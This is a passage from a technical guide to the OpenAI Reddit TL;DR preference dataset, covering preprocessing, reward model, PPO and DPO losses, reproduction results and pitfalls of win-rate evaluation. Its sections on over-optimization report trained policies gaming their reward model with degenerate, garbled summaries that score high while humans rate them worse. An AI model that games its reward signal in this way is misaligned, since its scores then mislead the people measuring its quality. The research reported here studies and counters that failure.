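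Until someone resolves this discrepancy, a paper that uses the released split for training should report 92,858 comparisons before any filtering, not 64,832. A reward model trained on that split also has slightly different training data from OpenAI's.

### Why validation is harder than training

The validation data contains many kinds of summary that are not in a reward model's training data. Huang and colleagues counted 241 pairings of policies in the Reddit validation data, compared with 47 in the training split. The four pairings that dominate the training split make up about 13% of the validation comparisons. The largest of these four, the reference summary against sup2, has 543 comparisons.

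Much of the validation data comes from OpenAI's later experiments. It includes summaries from the final RLHF policies and from language models with no fine-tuning on summaries. Other policies picked the best of up to 1,024 summaries by ROUGE score, and one PPO policy had reached a KL divergence of about 260. In 970 comparisons, labelers chose between the post's title and the reference summary.

This makes validation a good test of whether a reward model can judge unfamiliar summaries, which it has to do during reinforcement learning as the policy changes, though not every comparison is difficult. Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model agreed with labelers 50.8% of the time on batch 11, which is about chance, and 77.1% of the time on batch 13. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on which batches are in the test, and results from papers that sampled the validation split differently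 may not be comparable. It helps to report accuracy by batch or by pairing as well.

### Turning posts and summaries into model input

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's work with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and documented how they prepared the text. Their prompt gives the subreddit, title and post, each after a label in capitals and separated by blank lines. It ends with "TL;DR:", so the model continues where a Reddit user would write the summary. Supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and the final policy must all use the same template, because each stage starts from a model trained on the previous stage's format.

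The prompt may have at most 512 tokens. OpenAI had already removed posts with longer bodies, but a prompt can still exceed the limit because it also includes the title and labels, and because Pythia's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) divides text differently from OpenAI's. When a prompt is too long, Huang and colleagues delete the post's text after its last line break. This keeps the final "TL;DR:" in place and avoids ending the post mid-sentence. Cutting from the end of the prompt would instead remove "TL;DR:" first or, if a summary is already attached, the summary that the reward model is supposed to judge.

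Cutting whole paragraphs can remove far more text than necessary. In their example, a prompt shrinks from 519 tokens to 449, although only 7 tokens had to go. The poster describes blurting out "I love you" at a disastrous moment, and the deleted paragraph is the one in which the woman walks out. If a summary mentions her leaving, that detail would now look invented. Anyone using this method could count how many posts it shortens and check whether the results change without them.

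There should be no space after "TL;DR:" and one space at the start of the summary, because tokenizers of this kind usually treat a space as part of the word that follows. A stray space at the end of the prompt becomes a separate token and can cause strange output. The summaries in OpenAI's sample comparisons already begin with a space, but the sample reference summary in the filtered posts does not. Adding a space to every summary would therefore give some of them two, so it is safer to strip any leading spaces first and then add one.

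Each summary then needs a special token to mark its end. Shorter examples also need padding, meaningless tokens that bring every example in a group to the same length. Many programs use one token for both purposes, but Huang and colleagues advise against it. Training normally ignores padding, so it would also ignore the end marker, and the model would never learn to stop. They also take their reward model's score at the end marker, which they locate by finding the first padding token and stepping back one place. If the two tokens were the same, they would take the score at the last word instead.

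CarperAI's example code, which Weights & Biases published, uses the end marker as padding. It also puts a line break between the prompt and the summary where Huang and colleagues put a space. Neither choice prevents training, but a reward model trained this way may score summaries inaccurately if another program formats them differently.

Padding goes on the right when the input is a complete post and summary, and on the left of the prompt when the model generates a summary, so that the summary directly follows "TL;DR:". For Huang and colleagues' largest reward model, switching the padding side changed the average score by about 0.0005, which is negligible.

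The last setting is the maximum length. Reference summaries reach 53 tokens with Pythia's tokenizer (OpenAI limited the same texts to 48 tokens with its own), but summaries in the comparisons reach 169. A limit based on the reference summaries would cut off the longest summaries in the comparisons and could remove the sentence that decided a labeler's choice. Huang and colleagues allowed 638 tokens for a post and summary together in the Reddit comparisons, and 2,021 for the news comparisons. Scoring news with the Reddit limit would cut large parts of some articles.

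### Checks before training

The first pairs to remove are those with identical summaries. A reward model gives identical texts the same score, so it can't learn from these pairs in training or pick the preferred summary in testing. CarperAI's code removes them, along with any pair in which either summary has fewer than five words.

The second rule is more debatable because a three-word summary may be a processing error, but it may also be a real summary that a labeler rightly rejected, and a reward model has to learn that such summaries are bad. The code also applies both rules to the test data. Accuracy measured after this filtering is not quite comparable with accuracy measured on all pairs, so a paper should report the number of pairs removed from each split.

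The same post can appear in several comparisons with different summaries, which is useful. The same pair of summaries can also appear more than once because several labelers judged it, sometimes with opposite choices. Keeping every vote gives the model some information about how contested a comparison is, but also gives extra weight to the pairs that OpenAI used to check its labelers. Keeping only the majority choice for each pair avoids the extra weight. Grouping the records by post ID and the two summary texts, ignoring the order of the summaries, identifies these repeated pairs.

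A search for near-identical posts would find duplicates that matching by ID misses. OpenAI deleted posts with exactly the same text, but if someone posted a problem in r/relationships and then a slightly edited version in r/relationship_advice, the two posts would have different IDs and different text.

Posts shared between splits are the most serious problem, because they let a model score well on posts it was trained on. The comparison files need checking against each other, and the validation comparisons also need checking against the 116,722 posts used for supervised fine-tuning. A reward model normally starts from the supervised model, so if a validation post was in that training set, the reward model has already been trained to imitate the post's reference summary, which is often one of the two summaries it has to compare. These checks are harder on simplified copies that contain only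 prompts and summaries, so it is best to run the checks on OpenAI's full records before simplifying the data.

Leakage can also come from the training plan, even when the files are clean. In the first version of its experiment, CarperAI used the 6,447 validation posts as prompts for PPO and chose its final model by average reward on the same posts. After that, only the 6,553 test posts could be used to evaluate the policy fairly.

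## Training models on the comparisons and measuring the result

Training on the comparisons usually starts from the supervised model, with either PPO or DPO. The two methods also share most of their mathematics.

### The reward model's loss

A reward model starts as the supervised model with a small extra output layer, which produces the score. Training then lowers this loss on each comparison:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

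Here *x* is the post, *y*₁ is the summary the labeler preferred, *y*₂ is the rejected one and *r* is the score. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability.

Suppose the preferred summary scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. Equal scores would give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. The loss is therefore largest when the model confidently disagrees with the labeler, even if the labeler chose wrongly.

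The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predicted probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues fix the zero point after training by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries average 0. The probabilities need checking against real judgments. Huang and colleagues found that their models were more accurate when the score difference was larger, but that the accuracy did not match what the formula predicts, so a summary that scores 1 point higher than another may not be preferred 73% of the time in practice.

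### The PPO reward

The reward in PPO is the score minus the KL penalty:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives to summary *y* of post *x*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability under the supervised model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved.

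OpenAI set β to 0.05 for its main policies. If each token of a 40-token summary becomes about 1.65 times as likely as before, the logarithm is 20 and the penalty is 1 point. OpenAI's final policies had KL divergences of 18 and 14, so their average penalties were 0.9 and 0.7 points. The penalty also discourages the policy from always writing the same kind of summary.

PPO also needs a value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished summary. Stiennon and colleagues initialized it with the reward model's weights and kept it separate from the policy. Separate networks took more memory than a shared one but led to clearly higher rewards.

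### The DPO loss

DPO's loss follows from the PPO reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a known result: for any score *r*, the policy that maximizes the average PPO reward is

π*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible summary, which is far too many to compute. But solving the equation for the score gives

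*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

and the last term is the same for both summaries of a post. It cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)])

The first term measures how much more likely the preferred summary has become since supervised training, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The two terms serve as implicit scores for the summaries. Training gives the most weight to the pairs that these scores rank most wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

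The loss depends on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even while the preferred summary becomes less likely, as long as the rejected summary's likelihood falls more. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit scores of both preferred and rejected summaries generally fell during training.

### OpenAI's results in 2020

OpenAI's labelers preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a supervised model ten times larger, which had learned from the references alone, only 43% of the time. This is strong evidence for the value of the comparisons.

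The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy did better still, at about 70%, but its summaries were longer than the references. To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labelers' choices from which policies wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives an expected win rate of about 65% at equal length. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF and supervised models. The method assumes that extra length helps every policy equally, so the result is an estimate.

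OpenAI also trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size by about 1.8%. For anyone using the fixed public dataset, a larger model is the easier way to gain accuracy, but it takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days.

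### When more optimization makes summaries worse

A reward model only approximates what people prefer, so a policy trained against it can learn to produce summaries that score higher than they should. To see when this happens, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against their third reward model with a range of KL penalties. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

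Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model predicted further gains, but the labelers' preference for the summaries fell. At the extreme, higher reward model scores corresponded to worse summaries. One policy, at a KL divergence of about 250, summarized a post about a broken fridge with "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" followed by a plea for help. Its other summaries repeat much of the same wording. They still convey roughly what each post is about, which may be why the reward model kept giving them high scores.

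The KL divergence at which this begins depends on the method. OpenAI found that best-of-N sampling and PPO gave summaries of similar quality when their average scores were equal, but the PPO policies had moved farther from the supervised model. Choosing the best of 512 summaries corresponds to a divergence of only 5.2. A plot of quality against KL divergence can therefore make PPO look worse than it is.

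### The open reproduction

To reproduce OpenAI's work, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds, which are numbers that determine the data order and other chance details. OpenAI had searched for good learning rates and picked the best of 3 to 10 reward-model seeds. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for every stage and model, and included the failed runs in their results.

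The group trained each model for one pass over the 116,722 reference summaries and each reward model for one pass over the 92,858 comparisons. PPO then ran for one million episodes, or about 8.6 passes through the posts. In each episode, the policy writes one summary and receives a reward. The group turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it changes the probabilities from one calculation to the next and makes the KL penalty unreliable.

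| Reward model | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit validation data | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Lowest and highest accuracy by batch | 50.8%, 77.1% | 58.8%, 75.7% | 63.4%, 77.1% |
| Accuracy on news | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | About 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by about 2.2 percentage points per doubling of size, close to OpenAI's figure. Accuracy varied by less than half a point between seeds on the Reddit data, so the ranking of the three sizes is reliable. However, it does not hold on batch 13, where the smallest model scored 77.1% and the largest 74.5%.

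The agreement rates with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that the group used as an outside judge, are harder to interpret. The 1B reward model matches the labelers 63% of the time, so it is strange that it agrees with GPT-3.5 less than half the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the 1B model learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's, but they don't identify those preferences.

The group also used GPT-3.5 to compare the finished policies' summaries with the reference summaries. The best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of the time, and the policies at both larger sizes beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model. The PPO policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, but they still won more often among summaries of similar length relative to the reference.

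In two of the 1B runs, KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. One policy ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Both runs still earned higher rewards than the others, even after average KL penalties of about 2.5 and 4.3 points, so rising reward is not evidence of better summaries. Someone who trained a single 1B model could also have reached very different conclusions about PPO depending on which run they got.

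### Summaries that don't end

The reward model's output is meaningful only at the end marker and is almost always negative at earlier tokens, so PPO needs a rule for summaries that reach the length limit without an end marker.

Huang and colleagues always generate 53 tokens and discard everything after the first end marker. A summary with no end marker gets a fixed score of −1. This gives every summary a defined score and encourages the policy to finish within the limit. They suspect that OpenAI did the same, because summaries from its released model always end within the limit and its 2019 project used a similar rule.

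A score of −1 for unfinished summaries is a penalty only if finished summaries usually score higher. In one of the group's examples, the 6.9B reward model gives a complete summary from a supervised model −3.4, so the summary would have scored higher if left unfinished. It helps to score the supervised model's summaries before training and choose a value below most of them.

### Why DPO's implicit scores were less accurate

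Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same comparisons, in the same order and with the same learning rate. They checked how often these models' implicit scores were higher for the labeler's choice. This accuracy was lower than that of the ordinary reward models at all three sizes and across all four seeds.

They suspect three causes. An ordinary reward model's loss applies only at the end marker, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also includes β, which they set to 0.05 to match PPO. DPO may also be harder to optimize, because a reward model can change a score through its output layer, but DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

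Some arithmetic supports the last explanation. With β at 0.05, a difference of 1 between implicit scores requires a difference of 20 between the two logarithms. If each summary has 30 tokens and the change is spread evenly over all 60, each token of the preferred summary must become about 40% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 28% less likely. A larger β would require smaller changes, so repeating the experiment with several values would help separate the causes. The result also concerns ranking existing summaries, and a model that ranks them less well could still write good ones.

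### Later uses of the comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues made the dataset a standard test for DPO. They started from a supervised version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' summaries with the references. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always chooses the most likely next token. They had barely tuned DPO's β, so DPO might have done better with more tuning. Supervised training on only the preferred summaries hardly improved on the starting model, which suggests that the rejected summaries matter too.

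In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested whether the human labels are needed. They had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 language model judge the pairs in the dataset, and trained one reward model on its choices and another on the labelers'. They then trained a small PaLM 2 policy against each reward model, using a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the supervised model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each 50% of the time.

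The large model matched confident human labels 78% of the time, and a much smaller one only 62.7%. The policy trained on the smaller model's labels still beat the supervised model 68% of the time. So noisy labels can produce a good policy here, but this test doesn't show whether human labels would have an advantage with stronger models.

Much of the recent work tries to prevent over-optimization. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and update part of it during training, so that it can adapt as the policy changes. They report a 6.3% higher win rate on TL;DR than the baselines. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) studies the same problem in DPO and related methods. Its experiment uses a "golden" reward model both to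 label pairs of summaries and to judge the trained policies. This makes over-optimization easy to measure, but the win rates reflect only the golden model's preferences.

Other researchers question whether the human comparisons are the best training signal for every purpose. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) finds that training on preferences derived from automatic measures of factual accuracy improves accuracy more than RLHF on human labels does. This is plausible, since OpenAI's labelers weighed accuracy against several other qualities, and a method that targets accuracy alone should improve it more.

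### Why the win rates can't be ranked

| Source | Policy | Compared with | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B, PPO | References | OpenAI's labelers | 61% |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J, DPO | References | GPT-4 | About 61% |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, PPO | References | GPT-3.5 | Nearly 80% |
| Lee and colleagues | Small PaLM 2, human feedback | References | Human evaluators | 80% |
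| Lee and colleagues | The same policy | Supervised model | Human evaluators | 73% |

The last two rows describe the same policy, and its result differs by 7 points only because the opponent is different. The base models also differ in size and earlier training, so a higher win rate may have nothing to do with the method.

Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) compared Pythia models trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, against the supervised model. The PPO model won 70.4% of the time and the ReMax model 71.2% when GPT-4 was the judge, but 65.8% and 62.7% when a separate reward model was. The paper also used that reward model to find unsatisfactory summaries for its new method to correct. Adding the method to PPO on Llama-2-7B raised the win rate by 11.6 points as judged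 by the reward model, but only 4.1 as judged by GPT-4. The smaller gain is more believable because GPT-4 was not used to select those summaries.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the result. Rafailov and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. With the first prompt, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. For their main results, the researchers used the second prompt, which came closer to the human judgments.

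With the second prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of these comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 65%. But a small, consistent bias can change a win rate even if the agreement rate looks good. More recent evidence also suggests that model judges get large differences right. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which covers five summarization datasets, human summaries beat those of five language models 66% to 90% of the time according to crowd workers and 70% to 95% according to model judges, excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries. A gap of a few points between two training methods is much harder to judge correctly.

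Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries sampled from the same PPO policy at temperatures 1 and 0, and people preferred the temperature 1 summaries only 17% of the time. DPO was much less sensitive to temperature, so testing both methods at a single high temperature would exaggerate DPO's advantage.

Length affects both human and model judges. Huang and colleagues found that PPO's win rate rose with the length of its summaries, but they could not tell whether GPT-3.5 chose the longer summaries for their length or because they were better. Rescaling the rewards during PPO training made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate. At similar lengths, the policies trained with and without rescaling did about equally well.

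### What to report

The safest comparison trains every method from the same supervised model and has the same judge evaluate all of them. To let others interpret the results, a paper should give:

- the copy of the dataset, the number of comparisons left after filtering, and the validation batches used;
- the base model, the supervised model and, for PPO, the reward model's size and accuracy;
- β, the final KL divergence, the length limit and the score for unfinished summaries;
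- the sampling temperature, the number of test posts and the summaries that the policy competed against;
- the judge's exact version and prompt, the treatment of ties, and how often the judge agrees with people on a sample of the same comparisons;
- the average length of each policy's summaries, with a length-controlled win rate beside the ordinary one;
- the results for every seed, including failed runs.

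Model judges may be biased toward the summary in a particular position, first or second, so evaluators should randomize the order or run the judge on each pair in both orders. A paper that reports win rates should also give a margin of error. With 500 test posts, a 60% win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs.
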